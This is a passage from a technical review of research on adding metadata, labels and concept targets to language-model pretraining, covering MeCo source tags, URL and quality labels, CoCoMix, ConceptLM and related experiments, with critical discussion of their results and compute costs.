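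If a value label such as "harmful" works in the same way, the word itself contributes very little. The model would learn the label's meaning from the documents the classifier assigned to it, including any it mislabeled. The bitter lesson's objection to building in human knowledge also applies only weakly to source tags, because the only human knowledge in a random string is that certain pages share a website.

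Gao and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the faster learning. The model may learn which groups are useful and then learn more from them, as in the experiment with biographies, or the groups may help it organise what it learns, whatever their quality. The results with random strings are consistent with both explanations.

### A second test with mixed results

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) ran a similar experiment in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, the corpus of educational web pages. Each document's label was its full URL, placed between two special marker tokens. They left the space between the markers empty for a random tenth of the documents instead of using a cooldown.

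They tested each model with five-shot prompts, which put five solved examples before each question, and zero-shot prompts, which contain only the question.

| Label before each document | Five-shot average | Zero-shot average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Empty markers | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full address | 47.8 | 46.9 |
| Quality score | 46.6 | 45.8 |
| Topic and format | 46.7 | 46.3 |
| Address and quality score | 46.1 | 45.8 |
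| MeCo recipe | 46.7 | 46.2 |

In the five-shot tests, the model trained with addresses matched the standard model's final score after 60 billion tokens, 40% fewer than the standard model used. In the zero-shot tests, it scored only 0.2 points higher, so those results alone would show almost no benefit. Gao and colleagues also used five-shot tests for their main results.

The quality score had three levels, and the topic and format labels came from lists of 24 each. Neither kind of label helped, and adding the quality score to the address removed the address's benefit. Fan and colleagues suggest this may be because the two labels divide the documents in conflicting ways. The failure of these coarse labels fits Gao and colleagues' results, in which larger groups worked less well. In the later *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues found that finer quality and topic labels saved tokens, and that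 the gain from addresses held up when averaged over three runs.

The failure of MeCo's own recipe is harder to explain. Fan and colleagues point to differences in the training text, the models and the scoring software. The learning rate may matter too, since Gao and colleagues used a peak rate ten times higher for models of about the same size. Putting a web address before the text improved five-shot scores in both groups' experiments, but the cooldown version improved them only in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

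Perplexity fell faster at EPFL when the model had addresses, which also seems to conflict with the other group's results. EPFL measured perplexity on the training text, where nine in ten documents came with an address. A full address often contains the page's title, so the model can copy words from it. This makes the text easier to predict but doesn't show that the model has learned more.

Large developers have adopted the idea despite the mixed evidence. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a model that uses 11 billion of its parameters at a time, describes putting tags for content type, language, domain and source at the start of each training example. Unlike in MeCo, the model was also trained to predict the tags for roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens. After that, the tags stayed in place but no longer counted towards the loss. The developers hypothesized that the model had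 by then learned to use the tags, so all of the training signal could go to the text. Measuring what the tags contributed would require a second run without them, which is expensive at that scale.

### Why short prompts can suffer

An experiment with an artificial language may explain the gap between five-shot and zero-shot results. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with context-free grammars, whose rules each replaced one symbol with two or three others. Each sentence started as a single symbol and went through five rounds of replacement. For each round, a program chose one of two sets of rules at random, so there were 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars.

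The tags gave the choices for the first one, three or all five rounds. Half of the training sentences had tags, and the other half had blank tokens instead. After training, the researchers gave the models the beginning of a sentence, without tags, and checked whether the models completed it grammatically.

| Rounds tagged in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
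|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| 1 | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

The models trained with three or five tags failed almost completely when the prompt was only five tokens long. With longer prompts, the models trained with one or three tags scored a few points higher than the untagged model, but the model trained with all five tags never clearly outperformed it.

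Higuchi and colleagues found a likely reason by training linear classifiers, or probes, to recover the choice of rules from the models' hidden states. After five tokens, the probes did about as well as guessing on the models with three or five tags, and noticeably better on the model without tags. After 50 or 100 tokens, the difference had largely disappeared.

A little probability theory makes sense of this. Let x be the prompt, y the continuation and j the tag. When the tag is missing, a good prediction has to average over the possible tags:

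p(y | x) = Σⱼ p(y | x, j) · p(j | x).

The first factor is the prediction for a given tag, and the second is the probability of that tag given the prompt. Training with tags improves the first, because the model can learn one grammar at a time. But it gives the model less training in estimating the second, because the tag is often already in the input. When the page about bleach is tagged with the fire department's name, the model doesn't have to infer from "Never mix" that a safety warning is coming, so it may be slow to recognise one when the name is missing. Once a prompt is long enough to make the kind of text obvious, the second factor is easy to estimate, and only the improvement in the first remains.

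A five-shot prompt contains plenty of text from which a model can infer what kind of document it is in, while a zero-shot prompt contains much less. The EPFL results fit this account well. The perplexity results do as well, because in the artificial language, too, tags lowered the loss only when they were present at test time.

However, the artificial language exaggerates the problem. No source-tagged model of real text has had its performance collapse on short questions the way these models' did on five-token prompts. The experiment also had no cooldown, which trains a model to work without tags. The EPFL version of MeCo had one, but its zero-shot score was still half a point below the standard model's.

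### A theory of context that later disappears

Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025) proved in *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* that helpful text in the context can make learning exponentially faster, even when the model isn't trained to predict that text. Their task was to translate a string through a series of invented alphabets. At each step, the characters moved one place to the left, and then a phrasebook replaced every pair of characters with a pair from the next alphabet. The model had to produce the final string without writing out the intermediate strings. With five steps, each character of the answer depends on ten characters of the input.

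Like parity, this is hard because a huge number of possible translations are uncorrelated with one another. In the theory, the number of examples needed without help grows at least as fast as n raised to a multiple of d, where n is the size of each alphabet and d is the number of steps.

Zhu and colleagues first taught Llama 3.2, a pretrained model with three billion parameters, to use phrasebooks in its prompt, with new random phrasebooks for every example. Then they fixed one set of phrasebooks for it to memorise. Before each training example, they listed the phrasebook rules that the example required, leaving out some rules at random. They computed no loss on the rules. At test time, the model had no rules in its prompt. It learned the translation from about a tenth as many examples as ordinary training needed.

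The model learns from the rules missing from the list. If only one rule is missing, the error can only come from that rule, and the gradient points towards it. If many rules are missing, the gradient is much less accurate. In a simplified model of a transformer, a search procedure that drops one rule at a time needs a number of examples at most proportional to n⁶ · d · log d. For gradient descent, the proof covers only two translation steps, and the general case is a conjecture.

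Each of three changes reduced the model to guessing: giving it wrong rules, never leaving any rules out, and skipping the lessons in how to use a phrasebook. The second failure resembles what happened to MeCo without a cooldown, because a model that always has the context learns to depend on it.

The analogy with source tags is limited. A phrasebook contains the information that the model has to memorise, while a domain name contains hardly any of the facts on the page, and a random string contains none. Since random strings worked as well as real names, MeCo's gain probably has a different cause. Pretraining also starts from random weights, so at first the model can't use any context.

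After training, Zhu and colleagues prompted the model with the first half of each rule. It never completed a rule from the first four phrasebooks, even though it applied those rules correctly in every translation. Context can therefore change a model's output without making the model able to write out what it has learned, so labels might also teach a model things that nobody notices.

### Steering with real and invented addresses

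Source tags have a clearer effect on what a model writes. Gao and colleagues made up a web address for each of their test tasks, such as factquizmaster.com for the science questions, and put it before the prompt. They did not try several addresses and keep the best. Adding the address raised the MeCo model's average score from 56.7 to 57.2 and the standard model's from 55.7 to 55.8. On zero-shot common-sense questions, the MeCo model scored 54.7 with no address, 60.9 with the address of Fact Monster, a real trivia site, and 53.6 with the address of 4chan, a message board notorious for offensive posts.

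The model's last 16 billion training tokens contained no addresses, so the cooldown does not erase what it has learned about them. Invented addresses, however, depend on the meaning of their words. A model trained with random strings in place of addresses could learn just as much, but "factquizmaster" would not indicate to it how to answer.

At EPFL, Fan and colleagues used a method that can exaggerate a tag's effect. At each step the model computes a score for every possible next token, once with the tag and once without. The final score is

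score without tag + γ · (score with tag − score without tag).

At γ = 0 the tag has no effect, at γ = 1 it has its normal effect, and higher values push the text further in the tag's direction. GPT-4o rated continuations of 50 health prompts from 1 to 10. With γ = 1.5 and tags for a health topic and a knowledge article, the average rating of the model trained on such tags rose from 8.0 to 9.1. A standard model given the same tags stayed at about 7.7. These coarse topic tags had saved no tokens in training, so a label can be good for steering even if it doesn't speed up training. On history prompts, however, a high quality score helped the standard model more than the one trained on quality scores.

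In one example of steering with the same method, tags for a fashion blog moved the text, including its factual claims, towards what such a blog might contain. With γ = 2, the model continued "Julius Caesar was assassinated because" with "of his taste in makeup". With γ = 4, the reason given was that he wore too much jewellery.

Steering can also bring out facts that are true in one place and false in another. The school year starts in September in the United States but not in Australia, and a model that has learned both facts tends to give the more common one. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, trained models on news articles with the address, country and continent in front. They then asked 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, each for two countries, and counted how often the model's preference shifted towards the right answer in both cases. When all the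 models had the country in the prompt, training with tags raised the rate from 6.0% to 7.8% for models with one billion parameters and from 21.4% to 24.1% for models with three billion, a much smaller gain than came from tripling the model's size. *MAPLE* also reports signs that the tag lowered perplexity more when it was present at test time than when it was present only in training.

The most relevant result for safety is that prompting with only Wikipedia's domain name reduced toxic text, more so in the MeCo model than in the standard one. Gao and colleagues measured this by having an automatic classifier score 4,096 samples from each model. Wikipedia articles rarely contain insults, so a model that imitates them will rarely produce any. Keskar and colleagues had already warned that a model trained on such tags learns which statements are typical of which source, not whether those statements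 are right or wrong. The same knowledge would let a user ask for text in the style of 4chan. Gao and colleagues did not study how source tags interact with post-training, so their results leave open whether training with tags would affect the behaviour of a finished assistant that has no tag in its prompt.

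## The same tags as prediction targets

In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues put the same labels before the text in some runs and after it in others, where the model had to predict them. They kept the setup of the earlier EPFL study of web addresses, training models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens.

### What changes when the label moves

The label again stands between two marker tokens, but in a tenth of the documents the markers have nothing between them. The label's tokens count towards the loss only when the label comes last.

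There are two ways to write the probability of a document x together with its label m:

p(m) · p(x | m) = p(x) · p(m | x).

A model with the label in front learns only p(x | m), the second factor on the left. A model with the label at the end learns both factors on the right, so it is always trained to predict text without a tag in front and should not need a cooldown. Because the model processes text from left to right, a label at the end can help it predict earlier words only by changing the weights.

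Labels make better targets when they can be inferred from the text. On the page about bleach and ammonia, "household safety, public notice" follows fairly well from the text, but the web address doesn't, because the passage doesn't show which town's fire department published it. The loss would penalise the model for not knowing the town, and understanding the page better would not reduce that penalty.

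### Scores before and after the text

Besides web addresses, Fan and colleagues used two labels, one for quality and one for topic and format, each in a coarse and a fine version. The coarse versions were the earlier study's three-level quality score and its fixed lists of topics and formats. The fine quality score gave the same rating in two digits. For the fine topic and format label, an eight-billion-parameter language model generated a free-form description from a snippet of each document, for example "healthy cooking, personal blog". The standard model averaged 46.7 on nine tasks.

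| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, coarse | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, fine | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, coarse | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, fine | 47.3 | 47.3 |

The web address helped more than any other label when it came before the text but barely helped after it, as expected, since the text doesn't determine the address. The coarse quality score didn't help as context but added 0.4 points as a target, like the extra information in Caruana's small network. The fine topic label added 0.6 points in either position.

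With addresses or fine-grained quality scores before the text, the model reached the standard model's final score after 60 billion tokens, 40% fewer than the standard model used. Among labels placed after the text, fine-grained topics and coarse quality scores worked best, and with either one the model reached that score after 80 billion tokens, 20% fewer than the standard model.

The addresses and quality scores came with the dataset, so using them took almost no extra compute, but labeling the fine topics did take some. By the usual rule of thumb, an eight-billion-parameter model can read only about 11 billion of the 100 billion tokens before the compute it uses cancels out a 20% saving. The snippets would therefore have to be short for these labels to save compute overall in a single run at this scale.

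### How much of this could be chance

Two runs of the same training recipe score differently if they start from different random weights or process the data in a different order. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three standard runs with different random seeds averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tasks, with a standard deviation of about 0.25.

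Fan and colleagues averaged three runs for every label that beat the standard model, but they don't report doing so for the standard model itself. If their runs varied by the same amount, the difference between a three-run average and a single standard run would have a standard error of

0.25 × √(1/3 + 1) ≈ 0.29.

The gain of 1.0 from addresses is more than three times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be luck. The gain of 0.6 from fine topics is about twice the standard error, which is suggestive. The gain of 0.4 from appended quality scores is weak evidence, because about one of the ten combinations of label and position would gain that much by chance. Repeating only the runs that did well the first time may also have raised the averages slightly.

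The true variation may be smaller than this. Six of the models, including the standard one, either had no label or had one that made no difference, and all six scored 46.6 or 46.7. The partial reruns by Gao and colleagues also varied very little.

Scores on single tasks are much noisier than averages. In *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), the score on one set of science questions varied over a range of 1.7 points during the last 30 checkpoints of a single one-billion-parameter run. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for models of the same size, the standard deviation between full runs is as high as two points on most tasks for some datasets.

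Putting addresses before the text raised the score on eight of the nine tasks and left the ninth unchanged. The gain from appending topics came from only two tasks, with 3.8 points on predicting the last word of a passage and 2.7 on easy science questions, while the changes on the other seven roughly cancelled out. Predicting a topic at the end of a document might well train a model to keep track of the whole passage, but the result needs repeating because the gain depends on so few tasks.

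### Tokens without meaning

Some of the gain from putting labels before the text may not come from their content. Fan and colleagues added five new tokens to the vocabulary and put the same five in front of 90% of documents. These tokens carried no information about the document, yet the model scored 47.1, compared with 46.7 for a model with empty markers. If that gain is real, the fine-grained quality and topic labels added only 0.2 points more than the meaningless tokens did, and addresses added 0.6.

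The five tokens come first, so the model's hidden states for them are the same for every document. However, later words can draw on them to different degrees through attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens. On synthetic documents written to three levels of quality, the attention patterns differed more between levels than within them, with high-quality documents drawing less on the fourth token. The patterns did not separate by topic or format in this way. The model had apparently learned to use the tokens in a way related to quality, but Fan and colleagues did not test whether this explained the improvement in its scores.

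Attention can also be misleading. When a document had a web address, much of the attention went to "https://", which is nearly the same for every page. A model trained with only that part scored 46.6. The domain name alone gave 47.2 and the rest of the address 46.9, so both seem to contribute to the full address's 47.7. The part after the domain lowered the training loss almost as fast as the full address, which supports the earlier suspicion that much of the improvement in perplexity from addresses comes from copying.

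Combining two useful labels did not produce a larger gain. With both the address and the fine-grained quality score before the text, the model learned faster at first but finished about level with the standard model. With the address before the text and the coarse quality score after it, the model did no better than with the address alone. Addresses already indicate a good deal about quality, so it makes sense that the score added nothing. It is harder to explain why putting both labels first removed the benefit of each.

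### What the probes found

Fan and colleagues trained probes to predict a document's quality, its topic and, for Guardian articles by 13 journalists, its author. Probes on the standard model were the least accurate at all three tasks. Authorship probes were most accurate on models trained with addresses or fine-grained topics, and quality probes were most accurate on models trained with addresses or fine-grained quality scores.

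The authorship result is the most informative because none of the labels was designed to identify the author. Similarly, models trained with quality scores placed before the text represented topics more clearly than the standard model did.

These changes were not enough to make a model better at the tasks. Coarse labels placed before the text also made topics easier to recover, but they did not improve the average score.

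Fan and colleagues used probes to explain why appended fine quality scores did worse than coarse ones. The model trained with fine scores learned to predict both digits very accurately, although it could have learned only the rough value, since a fine score contains all the information in a coarse one. The probes recovered quality slightly better from its hidden states than from those of the model trained with coarse scores, but they recovered topic less well, especially in the early layers. Fan and colleagues suggest that the model had over-specialised in predicting scores at the expense of other skills.

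The task scores give this explanation little support. The model with fine scores got 36.5 on a set of questions about social situations, compared with 40.6 for the model with coarse scores. On the other eight tasks, both models averaged 48.0. Over-specialisation might conceivably harm only social reasoning, but the gap seems at least as likely to come from a peculiarity of that test.

### Word meanings as targets

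Labeling individual words provides far more targets than one label per document, and a dictionary can supply the labels without anyone annotating the text. *SenseBERT* (Levine, Lenz and colleagues, 2019) added such labels to the training of BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words. The model also had to predict what kind of thing each hidden word referred to, from 45 broad categories such as food, animal and artifact. The categories came from WordNet, a dictionary in which experts have grouped words by meaning.

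The dictionary lists a word's possible categories but doesn't show which one applies in a given sentence. "Bass" can be a food, an animal or an instrument. The auxiliary loss therefore accepted any category in the word's list A(w):

L_aux = −log Σ p(s | context), summed over the categories s in A(w).

A second loss term kept the model from settling too early on one of a word's possible tags. The ambiguity tends to resolve over many sentences. "This bass is delicious", "This chocolate is delicious" and "This pickle is delicious" are identical once the noun is hidden, and "food" is the only tag all three nouns share.

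| Test | BERT | SenseBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Word category, from fixed hidden states | 65.1 | 75.6 |
| Word category, after further training | 79.2 | 83.0 |
| General language tasks | 77.5 | 77.9 |

The advantage was large when a simple classifier had to read the category from fixed hidden states, but it shrank when both models could train on the test's examples. On general language tasks, it almost disappeared. A larger version of SenseBERT set a record of 72.1 on judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, compared with 69.6 for the large version of BERT. The labels therefore helped with tasks about word meaning but did little for others. The comparison may also overstate the labels' effect, because SenseBERT had a larger vocabulary and also received the possible categories as input.

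Two studies from 2026 returned to the idea with models that had already finished pretraining. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, gave a model credit for any word with the right meaning. In "this sticker can be placed here", "put" or "attached" would also do. If T is the set of acceptable words, their loss is

−log Σ p(t | context), summed over the words t in T.

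Suppose the model gives "placed" a probability of 0.3, "put" 0.2 and "attached" 0.1. The ordinary loss for "placed" is −log 0.3, or 1.20, while the new loss uses the sum of all three probabilities and is −log 0.6, or 0.51. The synonyms came from the model's 100 most likely next words. Either a filter kept those with similar enough internal representations, or a version of the model trained to follow instructions was used to select among them.

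Zhang and colleagues trained nine models with one to eight billion parameters on about two million tokens each. Afterwards, the models' sentence representations agreed more closely with human judgements of similarity, and their answers to science and factual questions improved, but their answers to common-sense questions did not. Using random words instead of synonyms worked less well, as did ordinary training on copies of the text with synonyms swapped in. Perplexity was about one to two points worse than after ordinary training on the same text, even though the models became better at predicting nouns, verbs and adjectives.

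The models got nearly the whole gain in similarity with either synonyms for only one word in each passage or a quarter of the data. This suggests the method brought out knowledge of synonyms that the models already had, so the result is poor evidence that such targets would save tokens in pretraining. When Zhang and colleagues then trained the models specifically to represent sentences, the later training overrode the effect.

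The second study, *Beyond Tokens* (Iyer, Somani and colleagues, 2026), shows how much perplexity can rise. It trained Llama-3-8B on either synonyms or more general words, such as "dessert" for "cake", by changing the loss or by putting the alternative words into the training text. With more general words in the loss, perplexity on YouTube comments was 333, compared with 85 after ordinary training. With synonyms in the loss, it was 1,282, compared with 184. Putting the alternatives into the text kept perplexity near the ordinary level and sometimes lowered it, so the paper's claim of lower perplexity holds only for that method.

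The form of the loss may explain part of the damage. Iyer and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the alternatives' probabilities, which penalises the model if even one alternative is unlikely. Zhang and colleagues added the probabilities first, so the model could give one word a higher probability than the others without penalty. But training on text with the alternatives swapped in also encourages the model to spread probability among them, so the form of the loss can't be the whole explanation.

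Iyer and colleagues also report better results on seven benchmarks, but these are weak evidence because the scores vary so much. One version of the method scored between 34% and 84% on the same language test, depending on the training text. The study also had 32 concept-trained models and only eight trained the ordinary way with matched data, so the best score was more likely to come from a concept-trained model even if the method made no difference.

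### An extra target that lowered scores

Extra targets can also make a model worse. In *Looking to Learn*, Ganescu, Salhan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on text and captioned images for the 2025 BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly as much language as a child encounters. They then added an auxiliary loss that rewarded the model for matching captions, or individual words, to the right images.

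| Training | Grammar | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction only | 74.3 | 50.0 |
| Also matching captions to images | 72.3 | 47.7 |
| Also matching words to images | 70.3 | 36.6 |

Ganescu and colleagues suggest that the extra task competed with learning grammar, but that alone would not explain why the model also got worse at questions about images, which the task should have helped with. Their other explanations fit better: matching needs more data and larger batches than they could use, the model received each image as a single compressed list of numbers, and the extra loss was applied only on every other pass through the data. The runs with extra losses also used batches twice as large, which halves the number of weight updates for the same data, so the losses may not have caused the whole decline.

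These targets described images, so the result is weak evidence about topic labels. But it shows that adding a target that seems sensible can hurt the main task more than it helps, particularly when there is too little data to learn the target well.

### Rewriting the text instead

A language model could rewrite a document instead of labeling it. Lee, Huang and colleagues tested how much a model learns from such rewrites (*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, 2026). They took 36 computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports that were too recent for their models to have seen. Another language model rewrote each one as a textbook chapter, a blog post and a set of questions and answers. They call these rewrites auxiliary views.

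In one test, Lee and colleagues resumed the original pretraining of a seven-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and mixed in different versions of the documents. They kept the total number of tokens from the documents and their rewrites the same each time, so including more rewrites meant repeating the originals fewer times.

| Added text | Questions on stated facts | Questions needing inference |
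|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Originals, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases of each | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and rewrites | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Rewrites only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The rewrites helped even with facts taken almost word for word from the originals. The exact phrases that the questions asked for were rarer in the rewrites than in the originals or paraphrases, so the rewrites did not help by repeating the answers more often. But the model trained only on rewrites was worse at reproducing the original wording.

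The rewriting model didn't need to be powerful. Accuracy on stated facts stayed between 38.5% and 40.5% across 11 different choices of model and settings, always above the 37.7% from paraphrases, and larger models did no better. Labelling and rewriting both require a model to read the document, so writing a new version of about the same length takes roughly twice the compute of writing a short label, but it produces a whole new document to train on instead of a few words.

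The two approaches have not been compared fairly. Lee and colleagues measured how well trained models absorbed 36 particular documents, while Fan and colleagues measured general ability after training from scratch. The benefit of rewriting also depended on model size. It was small at one billion parameters and grew from seven billion to 32 billion, the largest size tested. So at the 1.5 billion parameters that Fan and colleagues used, rewriting might not have been a better use of the compute. Fan and colleagues did not test whether appended labels still help at the sizes where rewriting does.

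## Concepts extracted from another model as training targets

Source, topic and quality labels sort whole documents into categories that people chose. A developer can also take labels from inside an already trained model. A program then picks several labels for each token without anyone having to list the concepts, so Sutton's objection to built-in human knowledge applies less. The main example is Continuous Concept Mixing (CoCoMix), which Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta introduced in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (2025).

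### Four labels for every token

CoCoMix gets its labels from GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters. It uses an existing sparse autoencoder for the hidden states halfway through GPT-2's layers. If h is one of those hidden states, the autoencoder calculates

c = TopK(E(h)) and ĥ = D(c).

E expands the 768 numbers in h to 32,768. TopK sets all but the 32 largest to zero, and D computes ĥ, an approximation of h, from those 32. Training minimises the squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖². Because the autoencoder can use only 32 numbers at once, many of the 32,768 come to represent something recognisable, such as web addresses or dates. These numbers are called features.

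Most active features have little to do with the next word. After "The two react to give off", GPT-2 might have active features for chemistry and for plural subjects, but only the first would help it predict "chloramine". CoCoMix therefore gives each feature an attribution score,

aᵢ = cᵢ · ∂log P(xₜ₊₁)/∂cᵢ,

where cᵢ is the feature's value before the TopK step and P(xₜ₊₁) is the probability that GPT-2 gives to the actual next token. The score estimates how much the feature contributed to the right prediction. (The paper prints the formula with the opposite sign, which would favour features that made the right token less likely. This is presumably a slip.) The four features with the highest scores become the labels for that position. Since the score depends on the actual next token, the labels also contain a hint about what comes next.

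The new model, or student, has to predict these labels partway through its own layers. A linear layer turns its hidden state into a score zᵢ for each of the 32,768 features, and the concept loss is

L_concept = −¼ Σ log softmax(z)ᵢ, summed over the four labels.

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The student's loss is lowest, at 1.39, when it gives each of the four labels a probability of ¼.

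CoCoMix then feeds the student's predictions back into the student. It keeps the highest scores, compresses them into a single vector ĉₜ = W·TopK(zₜ) + b, and inserts that vector after the token's hidden state. The remaining layers process the sequence h₁, ĉ₁, h₂, ĉ₂ and so on, which is twice as long as the original. The full loss is

L = Σₜ [−log P(xₜ₊₁ | h₁, ĉ₁, …, hₜ, ĉₜ) + λ·L_concept],

with λ = 0.1. The finished model does not need GPT-2, because the inserted vectors come from its own predictions. Unlike in a concept bottleneck, the ordinary hidden states also reach the later layers, so the model can ignore the concepts.

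### Results against ordinary distillation

Tack and colleagues trained models with 1.38 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text. The CoCoMix model matched the standard model's perplexity with about 43 billion fewer tokens, a reduction of 21.5%. MeCo's source tags, by contrast, reduced the number of tokens needed to match the standard model on test tasks but not on perplexity.

The usual way to train one model with the help of another is knowledge distillation. At each position, the teacher model supplies its probabilities for every possible next token, and the student's loss is

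−log P_student(xₜ₊₁) + λ·KL(P_teacher ‖ P_student).

The KL term is zero when the two models' probabilities match and grows as they diverge. After "can damage your", for example, a teacher might give "lungs" a probability of 0.4 and "eyes" 0.2, so the student learns about plausible words that didn't occur. Tack and colleagues used GPT-2 as the teacher and trained every model on 20 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on five tasks.

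| Student's parameters | Standard training | Distillation | CoCoMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 42.7 | 42.8 | 42.9 |
| 386 million | 46.8 | 47.0 | 47.5 |
| 1.38 billion | 48.7 | 49.1 | 49.7 |

Much of the one-point gain at the largest size comes from WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word refers to. CoCoMix scored 53.0 on it and the standard model 50.0, the same as guessing. Without that task, the gain is about half a point. Perplexity improved more consistently, falling from 14.3 to 13.9 at the largest size and by similar amounts at the other two.

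### Predicting and inserting

Tack and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on the smallest model. Training it to predict the concepts without inserting them lowered perplexity a little. Inserting the vectors without the concept loss had almost no effect, even though it added parameters. Doing both helped most. Inserting the concept vector separately also worked better than adding it to the token's hidden state.

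Choosing the features with the highest attribution scores as labels made training 17.5% more token-efficient than choosing the most active features. Much of CoCoMix's gain may therefore come from the information the labels carry about the next token.

In another test, the student predicted GPT-2's whole hidden state instead of selected features, and its performance dropped. Tack and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder separates meaningful concepts from noise.

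### The cost of a longer sequence

CoCoMix saves tokens but uses more computation on each one. In the 1.38-billion-parameter model, the first 6 of the 24 layers process the normal sequence and the other 18 process one twice as long. If every layer costs the same per position, the layers need

(6 + 2 × 18) / 24 = 1.75

times as much computation. The output layer does not process twice as many positions, and the standard model had slightly wider layers to match the number of parameters, so a fairer overall figure is about 1.7. Training on 78.5% of the tokens then takes 0.785 × 1.7 ≈ 1.33 times the computation of the standard run. Running GPT-2 and the autoencoder to produce the labels adds roughly another 5%.

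On this estimate, CoCoMix produces no net saving, since it would have to save about 41% of the tokens to break even. The finished model also generates text more slowly because it has to process the inserted vectors.

The labels seem to contribute something beyond extra computation. Tack and colleagues compared CoCoMix with pause tokens, which are learned vectors that carry no information about the text but give the model more computation before it predicts the next word. They inserted one per token at the same layer, so the two methods used about the same amount of computation, and CoCoMix had lower perplexity. But a developer with 70% more computation could also train a larger model or train for longer, and these would be stronger baselines than pause tokens.

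A token saving could still justify the extra computation if a developer is running out of text. CoCoMix gets as much from each token as a standard run gets from about 1.27. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues found much larger gains without concepts. They estimated that, with only 200 million tokens of text and no limit on computation, better regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its data, was equivalent to having 2.29 times as much text. A more elaborate recipe was equivalent to having 5.17 times as much. Those figures are for a far smaller dataset than CoCoMix's, but they show that there are strong alternatives to concepts for using computation to make up for limited data.

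### ConceptLM

*Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes ConceptLM, which extracts its concepts from the model being trained and so needs no teacher. The model averages the hidden states of every four tokens to get a block vector c. It cuts c into segments, 12 in one of the smaller models, and matches each segment to the nearest of 64 learned vectors, called codes. Two extra layers then predict the next block's vector, ĉ, by computing a weighted sum of the 64 codes for each segment and combining the sums. The model adds ĉ to the hidden states of the tokens, and the ordinary layers use the result to predict the next token.

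The training loss is

L = L_main + L_concept + L_code.

L_concept is the average of ‖ĉ − c‖², so it penalises the model for predicting a vector far from the actual block vector, not for choosing the wrong codes. L_code keeps the codes close to the hidden states they represent.

In Liu and colleagues' largest comparison with GPT-2-style models, ConceptLM matched the standard model's performance with 76% of the tokens or 81% of the computation. Unlike CoCoMix, ConceptLM still shows a saving after correcting for compute, because its extra layers process a sequence a quarter as long.

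However, the concept loss may not be the cause of the improvement. Liu and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens with different combinations of losses. The averages they report for three of the five models below don't match the nine task scores, so the table also gives averages recalculated from those scores.

| Model and loss | Printed average | Recalculated average |
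|---|---|---|
| ConceptLM, next-token loss only | 39.6 | 39.4 |
| ConceptLM, with code loss | 39.8 | 39.4 |
| ConceptLM, with concept loss | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| ConceptLM, all three losses | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| Standard model with two ordinary extra layers | 40.1 | 40.2 |

Neither additional loss made much difference alone, but together they added 0.9 points to the recalculated average. The full method still scored only 0.1 points higher than two ordinary layers. Random variation could easily account for differences of this size. Moving the concept layers to a different depth, while keeping all three losses, changed the average by as much as 0.9 points.

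This experiment can't show how much the architecture contributes, because it has no 160-million-parameter model without extra layers. A better comparison is with ContextLM, an earlier model that also builds vectors for blocks of tokens but has no codes and no explicit concept loss.

| Model size and family | Standard | ContextLM | ConceptLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GPT-2 | 43.9 | 45.0 | 45.1 |
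| 70 million, Pythia | 34.6 | 38.2 | 38.2 |
| 160 million, Pythia | 40.3 | 42.0 | 42.9 |
| 410 million, Pythia | 47.5 | 48.2 | 48.3 |

Only the 160-million-parameter model gained much from explicit concepts. In the other three rows, ContextLM accounts for nearly all of the improvement, so most of ConceptLM's gain appears to come from processing text in blocks.

Liu and colleagues also added the concept layers to the already trained Llama-3.1-8B and trained it on 9.6 billion more tokens. It averaged 47.6 on four tests, compared with 47.5 for the same model given the same extra training without the concept layers.

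### Extra targets without concepts

The text itself can supply extra targets. In multi-token prediction, additional output layers, or heads, try to predict tokens further ahead, so that after "Never mix" the model predicts both "bleach" and the "with" that follows it. With K extra heads, the loss is

L = L_main + λ·(1/K)·Σₖ Lₖ,

where Lₖ is the usual next-token penalty applied to the k-th head.

Multi-token prediction has often done little for general ability. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024), Gloeckle and colleagues found that models with seven billion parameters did not improve on multiple-choice tasks, although their summaries improved slightly. In *KORMo* (2025), a report on an open Korean model, a small model scored about two points lower with multi-token prediction than without it. In Teoh's *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026), a 1.2-billion-parameter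 model averaged 56.8 with or without it, though multi-token prediction took 26% more computation per token.

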